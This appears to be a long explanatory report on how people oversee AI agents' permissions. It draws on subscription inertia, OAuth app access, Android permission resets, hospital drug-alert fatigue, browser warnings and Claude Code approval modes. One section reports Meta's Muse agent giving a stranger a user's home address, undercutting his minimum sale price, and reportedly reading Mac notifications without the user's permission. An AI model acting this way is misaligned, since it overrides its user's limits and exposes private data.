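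The exact share is uncertain, partly because the model allows only perfect knowledge or none. A reader who vaguely distrusts free trials may therefore count as someone who knows her own failure rate. The result also depends on how the model explains inertia. In an alternative version, where cancellation costs vary over time and people may underestimate them, 77% of the population underestimate their future costs, with a confidence interval from 13% to 80%. Miller and colleagues consider their main conclusion robust, and the 35% gap in subscriptions does not depend on any model. That gap is good evidence that many readers expected a problem, but weaker evidence that they knew how large it was.

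The card study may make people in general look more naive than they are, because everyone in its sample had already agreed to automatic renewal. Sophisticated people who expected to forget to cancel may never have signed up, and people who cancel promptly had often left before their card was replaced. Miller and colleagues estimate that naive people were up to five times as common among those who accepted the auto-renewing trial as among all readers. Studies of people who have already let an AI agent act without asking can have the same bias.

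Knowing that they would forget to cancel helped sophisticated readers decline an offer, but it did not help them much once they had subscribed. When Miller and colleagues estimated the rate of failing to cancel separately for sophisticated and naive readers, the sophisticated ones still failed in about 90% of months, with a confidence interval from 73% to 91%.

This suggests that the best time for Ruth to act on what she knows about her own habits is January, when she sets up the agent. If she expects never to look at the permissions page again, she may be more willing to accept access that expires automatically than access that continues until she cancels it. The newspaper experiment supports this only indirectly. A reader whose trial lapses loses some articles and can get them back with one click, but an agent that loses access to a mailbox may stop in the middle of a task. A later section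 covers expiring agent permissions.

### What the law requires

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule. It would have required sellers to get a customer's clear agreement to recurring charges and to make canceling no harder than signing up (Jones Day, 2026). According to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule*, a federal appeals court struck the rule down on July 8, 2025, because the FTC had not carried out a legally required preliminary analysis. Because the court's objection was procedural, the FTC can try again.

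The ruling brought back a rule from 1973. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that the rule covers only "prenotification plans", in which a company announces a shipment, such as a book of the month, and sends it unless the customer declines. In March 2026 the FTC asked the public whether and how to amend the rule, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The request does not commit the FTC to a new rule.

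American subscribers still have some protection from the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices in general, and from ROSCA, a 2010 law that requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. Some local rules go further. Since October 1, 2026, companies in New York City have had to make canceling a subscription as easy as starting one (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

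The United Kingdom is about to require reminders as well. Parliament passed the underlying law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, in 2024, and the draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* would start the new system on January 1, 2027. In early December 2026, the draft still needed the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The regulations would cover only contracts made after the start date, so they would not help someone who forgot about a subscription in 2025.

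The Act requires companies to send a reminder roughly every six months, and another before the first full payment after a free or discounted trial, according to Subscription Compass' *Subscription renewal reminder rules in the UK*. The law firm Withers says customers will get 14 days to cancel without penalty after a trial ends or after certain longer contracts renew. Companies must also make cancelling straightforward and let anyone who signed up online cancel online.

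In *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*, Mann (2026) reports the British government's estimate that consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want, at an average of £14 a month per subscription. Those figures imply about 9.5 million unwanted subscriptions, or 6% of the 155 million in the country.

The share of that money that the new rules save depends on why people keep paying. The table compares the legal remedies with the required choice that Einav and colleagues simulated.

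| Remedy | Cause it addresses | If the subscriber does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cancellation (US and UK) | Switching costs | She keeps paying |
| Reminder every six months (UK, from 2027) | Inattention | She keeps paying |
| 14 days to cancel after a trial or long renewal (UK, from 2027) | Inattention, if the first charge or a notice alerts her | She keeps paying |
| Subscription ends unless renewed (simulation) | Both | The subscription ends |

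Britain's combination addresses both inattention and switching costs better than the American rules, which mostly make cancelling easier. The British reminders come every six months, like the required choice in the simulation, but they are weaker. A reminder would have the same effect as a required choice, removing 45% of the extra revenue, if inattention were the only cause and every subscriber read and considered it. It would remove nothing if switching costs were the only cause, because subscribers would already know what they were paying for.

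Many real subscribers will do nothing when a reminder arrives, like most of the Medicare members who received letters about their new plans.

The British rules also concern payments rather than the permissions a user gives an AI agent. If Ruth lived in London and paid a monthly fee for her agent, the company would have to remind her twice a year that she was paying for it, but not that the agent could still read her email and write to removal firms.

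## Connected apps: access that is granted once and rarely reviewed

An app that can read someone's email can keep that access for years, with no regular reminder like the monthly charge for a subscription on a bank statement. People connected apps to their online accounts long before AI agents existed. Agents like Ruth's generally get access in the same way, so these people's habits are a useful guide to how she will treat hers.

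### How an app keeps its access

Most large account providers, including Google, use a standard called OAuth, which lets an app into an account without giving it the password. When Ruth connects her Google account to her agent in January, the process has five steps:

1. The agent's company sends her to a Google page, where she signs in.
2. Google shows her a consent screen, which names the app and lists the scopes it wants. A scope is one type of access, such as seeing calendar events or sending email.
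3. If she agrees, Google issues the app two long strings of characters, an access token and a refresh token. The app attaches the access token to each request it makes, for example for today's unread messages.
4. The access token expires, typically after about an hour. The app sends Google the refresh token and receives a new access token.
5. The app repeats step 4 whenever it needs to, until Ruth revokes its access or the refresh token stops working for some other reason.

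Ruth takes part only in the first three steps. An access token expires soon after it is issued, which limits the damage if a thief copies it. But expiry doesn't protect her from an app she no longer wants, because the app can get a new token without her.

To revoke access, she goes to Google's page of third-party connections, finds the app, opens its details and confirms the removal. This probably takes a minute or two once she thinks to do it. Google warns that the app may keep the data it has already received. To have that data deleted, she must go to the app's own website.

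### What people found on their own accounts

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, studied how well people know which apps have this kind of access. In spring 2021 they surveyed 432 Google users, and 52% recalled giving an app access to their account. For a second survey, 214 of these users installed a browser extension that read the list of connected apps on their account, spent a minute exploring the list, and answered questions about it.

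Participants often didn't remember giving apps access. In the first survey, 95 of the returning participants said they had never done so or weren't sure, but the extension found at least one connected app on 52 of their accounts. In all, 143 of the 214 people had connected apps, with a median of three each, and one person had 49. The apps had held access for an average of 285 days, and the oldest for almost seven years.

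The survey then asked about up to three apps per person: the newest, the oldest and one that the extension picked at random.

| App | People asked | Remembered authorizing it | Did not know it could access account data | Had used it in the past week | Wanted to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 117 | 74% | 35% | 43% | 30% |
| Oldest | 143 | 81% | 33% | 51% | 20% |
| Random | 85 | 79% | 33% | 34% | 27% |

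The differences between the rows are not statistically significant, so this study is not evidence that people want their oldest connections least. Participants wanted to remove 86 of the 345 apps, or about a quarter. Of the 143 people with apps, 33% could not remember authorizing at least one of the apps they saw, and 43% wanted to remove at least one.

Recent use predicted whether people wanted to remove an app much better than age did. The odds that someone wanted to remove an app were about a sixth as high if they had used it within the past month. People had not recently used, or could not remember using, about one in five of their apps.

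Some participants thought they had already removed an app because they had deleted it from their phone. Deleting a phone app does not revoke its access to a Google account, and the company behind it may still hold a working refresh token. A few others assumed that Google vouched for connected apps. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google."

Most of these people had rarely or never looked at the list before. Of those with connected apps, 18% said they reviewed them monthly or yearly, 56% said "rarely" and 24% said "never". The paper's introduction gives the combined share of the last two groups as 79%, but the counts in its results (115 of 143) give 80%.

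### What people wanted to do next

After seeing the list, 95% of participants wanted an email reminder to review it at least once a year, and 55% wanted one every month. Some 91% supported requiring users to reapprove each app at least once a year. About half said they would change their settings, and 71% planned to review their apps again in six months.

These are stated wishes, and Balash and colleagues did not check later whether anyone had removed an app. The gap between what people say they want and what they do can be large, as it was for the employees who planned to save more for their pensions. Balash and colleagues also warn that participants may have given the answers they thought researchers wanted, which would make the figures an upper limit on what people do. The same bias probably makes the 80% figure too low, because some people who never check their apps may have said that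 they do.

Some of the wishes would also be impractical. Of the participants, 53% wanted apps to ask for approval every time they accessed the account. Under that rule, an agent that checked Ruth's mailbox every five minutes would ask her 288 times a day.

The study's survey made participants look at their connected apps but did nothing to make removal easier. Of those with apps, 43% then found something they wanted to remove, which suggests that many unwanted connections had stayed in place through inattention. This doesn't rule out the effort of removing apps as another reason, because only a record of actual removals could show how many people would follow through. Most of the remaining 57% were probably content with the apps they had.

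The 43% also suggests what share of reviews might end in a change, which helps in estimating the review rate λ from the number of users who change a setting. For connected apps, 43% is probably near the top of the range, because most participants were taking their first look in a long time, and someone who reviews her apps every month should find less to remove. The survey is less useful for estimating λ directly, since "rarely" could mean every two years or every ten.

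Two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and the study covered only Google accounts. But phone users express similar wishes. In a survey of Android users that Balash and colleagues cite, 80% wanted to deny at least one permission that an app had requested. They also cite studies which found that about a third of a sample of Android apps, and 90% of 150 Facebook apps examined in 2008, had more access than they needed. People on phones and social networks therefore had good reason to change their settings, but these figures don't show how many did.

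Reviewing every app by hand would also be tedious. The average Android user installs more than 50 apps and leaves many of them unused for long periods, according to the Android Open Source Project's documentation.

### How Android removes permissions from unused apps

If a person doesn't use an app for "a few months", Android now automatically withdraws permissions the app had to request through a prompt, such as access to location or contacts. Android 11 introduced the feature, and the Android Developers Blog (2021) announced that it would reach billions more devices from December 2021, including phones running versions as old as Android 6. It is on by default for apps built for Android 11 or later, and users can turn it on for many apps built for earlier versions.

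A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company didn't want to give an exact figure for the waiting period because developers could use it to game the system. However, anyone with the right developer tool can read the setting on their own phone. *Android 12*, a post on the personal blog billauer.co.il, reports a value of 7,776,000,000 milliseconds, which is 90 days.

Android tells the user after it has reset an app's permissions, as The Record's *Google will extend permission auto reset feature to older Android versions* explains. She can ignore the notice. If she opens the app again and it still needs her location, it has to ask her. Connected Google apps, by contrast, keep their access until she revokes it.

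Since Android 12, the phone also "hibernates" unused apps. A hibernating app cannot run background jobs or send notifications until the user next opens it.

Android does not apply the rule to apps that administer a company's devices or to permissions that an employer has fixed by policy. Users can also exempt any app in its settings, and 9to5Google notes that developers may ask them to do so if people expect the app to work mainly in the background. The Register gives the example of a child-safety app that relies on location data. A parent may not open it for months but would still want it to work.

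To measure how much unneeded access the feature has removed, researchers would need to count the permissions Android withdrew and the share that users later restored, rather than the phones that have the feature. If users restored only a few, that would suggest the rule mostly removes access that nobody misses. The survey of Google users gives some reason to expect this, because respondents were far more willing to remove apps they had stopped using.

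Facebook adopted a related rule for connected apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a personality quiz had collected data on millions of people, including friends of those who took it. Balash and colleagues write that Facebook lets an app's access expire periodically and then requires the user to authorize it again. They suggest that Google do something similar, either once a year or when an app has gone unused.

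### What happens when people disconnect a personal agent

Matt Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps after it gave a stranger his home address. According to Grantham-Philips, Muse also appeared to tell a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for a different item, and Meta acknowledged the error. Even so, Robb said he would consider turning Muse back on, and he has since been testing Grok Bot.

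Robb's reaction may not be typical. He reviews consumer technology for a living and was trying Muse as an experiment, so he had more reason than most users to investigate what had gone wrong. The problem was also more obvious than most mistakes with email or files.

A user may also disagree with the company about what he has granted. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that users have to turn on both the Mac's "Full Disk Access" setting and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had not granted those permissions. Whoever is right, a user who believes he never gave an agent access to his messages has little reason to check. On October 2, 2026, Apple said it would add controls to the Mac because agents could reach mail, messages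 and browsing history without users fully understanding it.

Disconnecting an agent stops it from collecting more data, but the company usually keeps what it already has. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can share memory with ChatGPT. Grantham-Philips reports that turning this sharing off doesn't automatically delete the information a Dot has already received. OpenAI lets users request deletion, though their rights vary by location. Muse has options for deleting message history and other information.

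Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) similarly distinguishes between revoking access and deleting data. Instinct is a personal assistant from a startup of the same name. A user who links her Google account gives it access to her Gmail, calendar, files and tasks. She can revoke this access in the settings or by telling the agent to disconnect, but to remove what Instinct has already collected from Google, she has to request deletion or delete her Instinct account.

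Unless the user opts out, Instinct may also train its AI models on information from her use of the service, but not on data that comes directly from her Google account. Opting out affects only future training. Models already trained on her data remain in use, so a user who opts out after a year cannot fully undo the effect of the default.

Because these policies let a company keep data after a user disconnects an account, a late review protects less than an early one. If Ruth disconnects her mailbox in December, her agent's company may still hold eleven months of her correspondence, including messages from friends and family, who have no settings page to check. The policies are not evidence that a company has misused any of this data.

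Google plans to make the deletion automatic for its own services. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) describes new terms that apply from February 1, 2027, to AI agents that connect to Gmail, Google Drive and related products. When a user disconnects, the company will have to delete the data it obtained from these services. It may process the data only for active tasks that the user has authorized. Google will also be able to set a 30-day limit on how long a company keeps certain material derived from the data, such as user profiles and searchable indexes of a mailbox.

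The terms also require agents to go through Google's own servers. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that developers and business customers complain this will make agents harder to build. The main benefits are limited for an inattentive user. Automatic deletion helps Ruth only if she disconnects the agent. A 30-day limit would apply even if she did nothing, but an agent that still had access to her mailbox could read it again and rebuild the index every month. The limit would matter more if the agent had lost its access.

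### Why a disuse rule misses an active agent

Android's rule works because people who want a phone app usually open it from time to time. An AI agent's activity doesn't show that anyone still wants it, because the agent can work every day for someone who has forgotten about it.

Suppose Ruth has an Android phone and stops opening her agent's app in January. By April, the phone may withdraw the app's access to her location and photos. But an agent like Muse runs in the cloud and can keep using the tokens for her email and calendar, which the phone's rule does not cover. Hibernation could make her oversight worse, because it blocks the app's notifications while the agent continues to act. If she exempted the app so that it could work in the background, the phone would also leave its permissions in place.

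A rule at the account provider could end the agent's access to Ruth's email, but the rule would have to define disuse suitably. The table applies three versions of a 90-day rule to three cases, one per column. The first is an ordinary app that neither the user nor the company behind it has used since she connected it. The second is an agent that answers routine mail for someone who no longer opens it. The third is Ruth's agent, which she uses daily and which still has permission to write to removal firms even though she has moved.

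| Access ends after 90 days without... | Abandoned app | Agent that its user ignores | Ruth's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user opening the app | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| any request from the app to the account | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| any use of that particular permission | Ends | Continues for mail | Only the unused permission for removal firms ends |

All three versions catch the abandoned app. The second is the easiest for an account provider to apply, because the provider can see every request that reaches the account. However, it counts the agent's own activity as a sign that the user still wants the agent. Some providers already cancel refresh tokens that go unused for months, but an agent that checks for mail every few minutes will never reach that limit.

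The first version would cut off agents that their users ignore, but also some that are doing exactly what their users want. It would do nothing about Ruth's agent, because she opens it every evening to skim the summary. A person can use an agent every day for a year without reviewing what it is allowed to do, including whether it should still have her payment card.

Only the third version removes the permission Ruth forgot, and it would do so without her help. It requires the provider or the agent's company to define permissions narrowly and track each one separately. If the agent had one broad permission to send email, every reply to the dentist would preserve its ability to write to removal firms. The rule would also remove permissions needed only once a year, such as access to tax records, from users who would then have to grant them again each time.

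Even this version fails if the agent uses an old permission in a way the user would object to, because that action counts as use and restarts the 90 days. In Robb's case, Muse used its "always allow" permissions almost immediately, so no rule based on disuse would have protected him. A permission with a set end date expires even if the agent keeps using it, and a later section covers such limits.

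## Hospital drug alerts: what happens when a system keeps asking

People with connected apps rarely get a reminder that an app still has access. But when doctors prescribe by computer, warnings interrupt them many times a day. Their responses show how Ruth might react if her agent kept asking for approval.

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. If it finds a possible conflict, it shows an alert that describes the danger and often recommends a response, such as a different dose, closer monitoring or stopping one of the drugs. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, a 2019 study of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, describes a typical design. The doctor could click "Erase Order", which counted as accepting the alert, or "Override", which closed the alert and let the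 order through.

An override therefore means only that the doctor went ahead with the order. The doctor had usually thought about the order before the alert appeared, whereas Ruth's agent prompts her about actions that it chose. Ruth has more reason to read her prompts, but she may know less about what she is approving.

### How often doctors override alerts

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) report an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an average of 90%. Nearly all the variation among those 16 studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance, so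 neither average reliably predicts the rate at a particular hospital.

A high override rate is not necessarily a failure, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the risk or the alert did not apply.

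Doctors can also follow an alert's advice and still register an override. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did, well over half of these overrides followed the alert's advice. But choosing a reason from a menu takes one click, and O'Sullivan and colleagues caution that answers like "Will monitor" are weak evidence about fatigue.

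Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Some of that range must come from differences in the alerts, and some from how strictly reviewers judged the overrides.

Researchers often blame alert fatigue without measuring it. The term describes people responding less to warnings as these become frequent and mostly unimportant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined the term in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a proxy. They propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. By that standard, a doctor who correctly overrides 90% of alerts in both her first month and her fiftieth is not fatigued.

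Alerts can be useful even if doctors override most of them. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), 58 of 69 studies found that alerts improved prescribing. The randomized trials, which are more rigorous, found an improvement less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). Drug interaction alerts have not been proven to make patients healthier, according to *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024.

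### Too many alerts, or the same one too often

Doctors might stop responding to alerts because they get more than they can sort through (overload), or because they have seen a message so many times that they stop noticing it (habituation). Sending fewer alerts addresses overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look addresses habituation.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centers in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall further. The reminders are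 a better test because a typical clinician accepted about 19% of them.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. The number of patients they saw made no difference, so a busy schedule alone does not explain the decline.

If each extra reminder caused the 30% drop in acceptance, adding reminders would soon reduce the total number a doctor accepted. Suppose a doctor who gets one reminder per visit accepts it 40% of the time. With three per visit, she would accept each one 19.6% of the time, or 0.59 per visit in total. With five, she would accept each one 9.6% of the time, or 0.48 per visit.

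But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than changing how many reminders each one received, and those who got more reminders may have had patients with more complicated problems. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which points to such hidden differences because simple overload would not predict it. A randomized trial of public health messages, which Ancker and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that volume matters. In that trial, each additional message per week lowered clinicians' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

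About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the alert for the same patient that year. When the share of repeated reminders was five percentage points higher, acceptance was 10% lower. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats. These overrides may not reflect fatigue, since a doctor who had a good reason to prescribe two drugs together in March usually still has that reason in June.

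Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, showed an early peak and then a drop. Many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and these clinicians were already getting thousands of others. They may have grown used to the pop-up window long before the new messages appeared. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Overload has somewhat better support, but habituation probably plays a part in some settings. An agent's prompts could cause both, because they may be numerous and look almost identical whether the action is replying to the dentist or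 sending someone Ruth's address.

### Removing alerts and ranking them

In January 2014, Bayview stopped showing interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity and kept only the "severe" ones. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The researchers looked at orders that triggered only one alert, so they could tell which alert a doctor was responding to.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
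|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Duplicate order | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled but was still very low. The increase may be misleading, because the "before" figure includes both intermediate and severe alerts. If doctors had always accepted severe alerts more often, removing the intermediate ones would raise the rate without changing anyone's behavior. The hospital had hoped doctors would pay more attention to alerts about allergies and duplicate orders, but they did not. The number of interaction alerts they accepted fell from 398 to 175, and some of the cancellations this prevented may have been useful.

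A Dutch trial had a more encouraging result. Nine intensive care units switched in random order to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that after the switch, patients received 12% fewer such combinations relative to the number of drugs given. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that the trial included 9,887 patients. Its outcome is more informative than override rates because it measures what patients received. However, only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand, so part of the improvement may come from introducing alerts rather than from removing poor ones.

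Hospitals can also keep the less serious alerts but make the dangerous ones stand out. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Doctors complied with 29% of all alerts at the center that displayed them differently according to severity, and with 10% at the center that did not.

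For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% at the center that ranked alerts by severity and 34% at the other. But the first center's software blocked those orders, so the 100% is weak evidence that people paid attention to the alerts. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer comparison, with compliance of 29% at the first center and 10% at the other. Nobody randomly assigned the hospitals to a system, so they may have differed in other ways.

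Making every alert less intrusive would probably not help. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to ones they could ignore. The study suggests limiting how often an alert reappears, for example to two or three times per visit. Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

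### A stop that doctors could not simply dismiss

An ordinary alert is a "soft stop", which a doctor can click away. A "hard stop" blocks the order altogether. A "nearly hard stop" blocks it unless the doctor confirms in a deliberately inconvenient way that the patient needs the drug, as Penn Medicine explains in its account of a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. The researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, into two groups (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who prescribed both drugs, as was already hospital policy.

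In the other group, the software blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor whose patient urgently needed the antibiotic had to call the pharmacy or state that it was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group. In the control group, it happened on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the software would have shown an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

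Monthly checks also found four patients whose treatment the stop had disrupted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. The other two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the stop disrupted treatment for about one in 13 of them.

The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Even so, the university's ethics board ended the trial early, after about six months. The board had initially questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure the new alert would work and did not want to deny it to the control group.

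The trial shows that a compulsory stop can have serious drawbacks even when its target is well chosen. Strom told Penn Medicine that the interaction the stop targeted was one of "the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", but some patients still need both drugs. The trial doesn't show whether the stop did more good than harm. That would require counting the bleeding it prevented, which Strom and Schinnar say would take a further review of patients' records.

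Compulsory stops are less defensible when they appear all the time, because people can get used to ignoring them while the stops still block drugs that patients need. At an English hospital, an alert about blood clots blocked every drug order until the doctor completed a risk assessment or pressed an override button and gave a reason. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, a doctor described clicking through a stack of orders without always looking. The doctor forgot the override for one order, and the patient's potassium went unprescribed until a colleague asked about it.

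Compulsory stops for AI agents make most sense before rare actions that could do serious harm and can safely wait. Changing the bank account that receives Ruth's salary is a better candidate than buying a train ticket ten minutes before departure.

### Browser warnings that most people heed

Data from web browsers are strong evidence that people do not ignore nearly every warning, despite override rates of 80% or 90% for drug alerts. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the website.

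| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be trying to steal information | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings about malicious software and stolen information were almost always correct, and most people heeded them. The identity warnings were less reliable. They could mean that an attacker was intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner had made a technical mistake. This fits the hospital evidence that people discount warnings that are often wrong.

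Chrome users clicked through the identity warning about twice as often as Firefox users, and reliability does not explain the difference. Firefox required three clicks to proceed and Chrome one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much, because 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Firefox's warning also included a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted", which probably discouraged some users from proceeding. Chrome did not let users proceed at all to some important sites, so its figures exclude those cases, which could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

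Firefox also remembered an exception by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one (50%). In Chrome she makes the same choices but sees ten warnings and clicks through nine (90%). Remembering her answer spares her eight warnings but creates a standing permission, much like "always allow" on an agent's prompt.

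Technical skill did not make people more careful. Linux users, who probably know more about computers than average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked through 8.9%. Expertise may not protect programmers who tire of approving a coding agent's actions.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues later redesigned Chrome's identity warning. They failed to make it easy to understand, but nearly 30% more users stayed away from the risky site. A good design can therefore protect people who don't understand the danger. This works for browser warnings because leaving the page is usually safe, whereas in the Philadelphia trial, stopping a drug order could leave a patient without a necessary drug.

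### How many prompts does it take to prevent one harm?

Even a careful reader has to get through many prompts if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one in 200 of the actions Ruth's agent asks about would be harmful, that she reads every prompt, and that she refuses a harmful one with probability d. On average, the number of prompts she reads for each harm she prevents is

200 / d.

If d is 80%, she reads 250 prompts per harm prevented, which takes 25 days at ten a day. If d is 50%, she reads 400, and if it is 10%, she reads 2,000. She will also refuse some harmless actions. If she refuses 2% of them and d is 80%, she blocks about five harmless actions for every harm she prevents.

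Now suppose she reads a random quarter of the prompts and approves the rest by reflex. With d still at 80%, she still reads 250 prompts for each harm she prevents, but the agent has to show her 1,000 prompts for her to read that many. Five of those 1,000 concern harmful actions, and she approves four of them.

A filter could reduce the number of prompts by approving actions that look safe. Suppose it approves 90% of the harmless actions without asking her, but also 10% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 actions, five of them harmful.

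| | No filter, reads a quarter | Filter, reads a quarter | Filter, reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts shown | 1,000 | 104 | 104 |
| Prompts read | 250 | 26 | 104 |
| Harms prevented, on average | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Prompts read per harm prevented | 250 | 29 | 29 |

The filter saves Ruth a lot of reading in either case. But if she still reads only a quarter of the prompts she sees, she is slightly less safe than before, because the filter approves some harmful actions by mistake. She has to read at least 28% of the remaining prompts to prevent as much harm as she did without the filter. If she reads them all, she prevents more than three times as much. Seeing fewer prompts may well make her more attentive, but Bayview's doctors paid no more attention to allergy and duplicate-order alerts after the hospital removed most of its drug-interaction alerts.

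## Claude Code: how approval changes with experience

Programmers who tire of a coding agent's approval prompts can switch them off, whereas doctors cannot switch off a hospital's drug alerts. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software, is useful for studying how people use that freedom because Anthropic has published figures comparing new and experienced users.

### How Claude Code asks for permission

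A programmer gives Claude Code a task, such as fixing a bug. Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands on her computer until it finishes, has a question or needs her approval. How often it needs approval depends on the permission mode, and Anthropic now offers six.

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files and runs commands that only look things up |
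| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder |
| Plan | Researches the task and proposes a plan, but leaves the code alone until the user approves |
| Auto | Takes most actions, after a second AI model has reviewed the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Takes only actions that need no approval or that the user has allowed in advance, and refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Takes almost any action, with no review |

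In Manual mode, the user can also create a standing permission by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a rule that allows a whole type of command.

Until August 2026, new sessions started in Manual mode by default. Now they default to auto mode on every plan, at least in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The main study of users' habits predates auto mode, which first became available in March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

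### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a set of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic could see the context of each call but could not link the calls into sessions. The researchers could not read the underlying records for privacy reasons, so Claude classified them, for example by task complexity and whether a human seemed to be involved.

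Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of Claude Code sessions ran on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without approval prompts. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude begins working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

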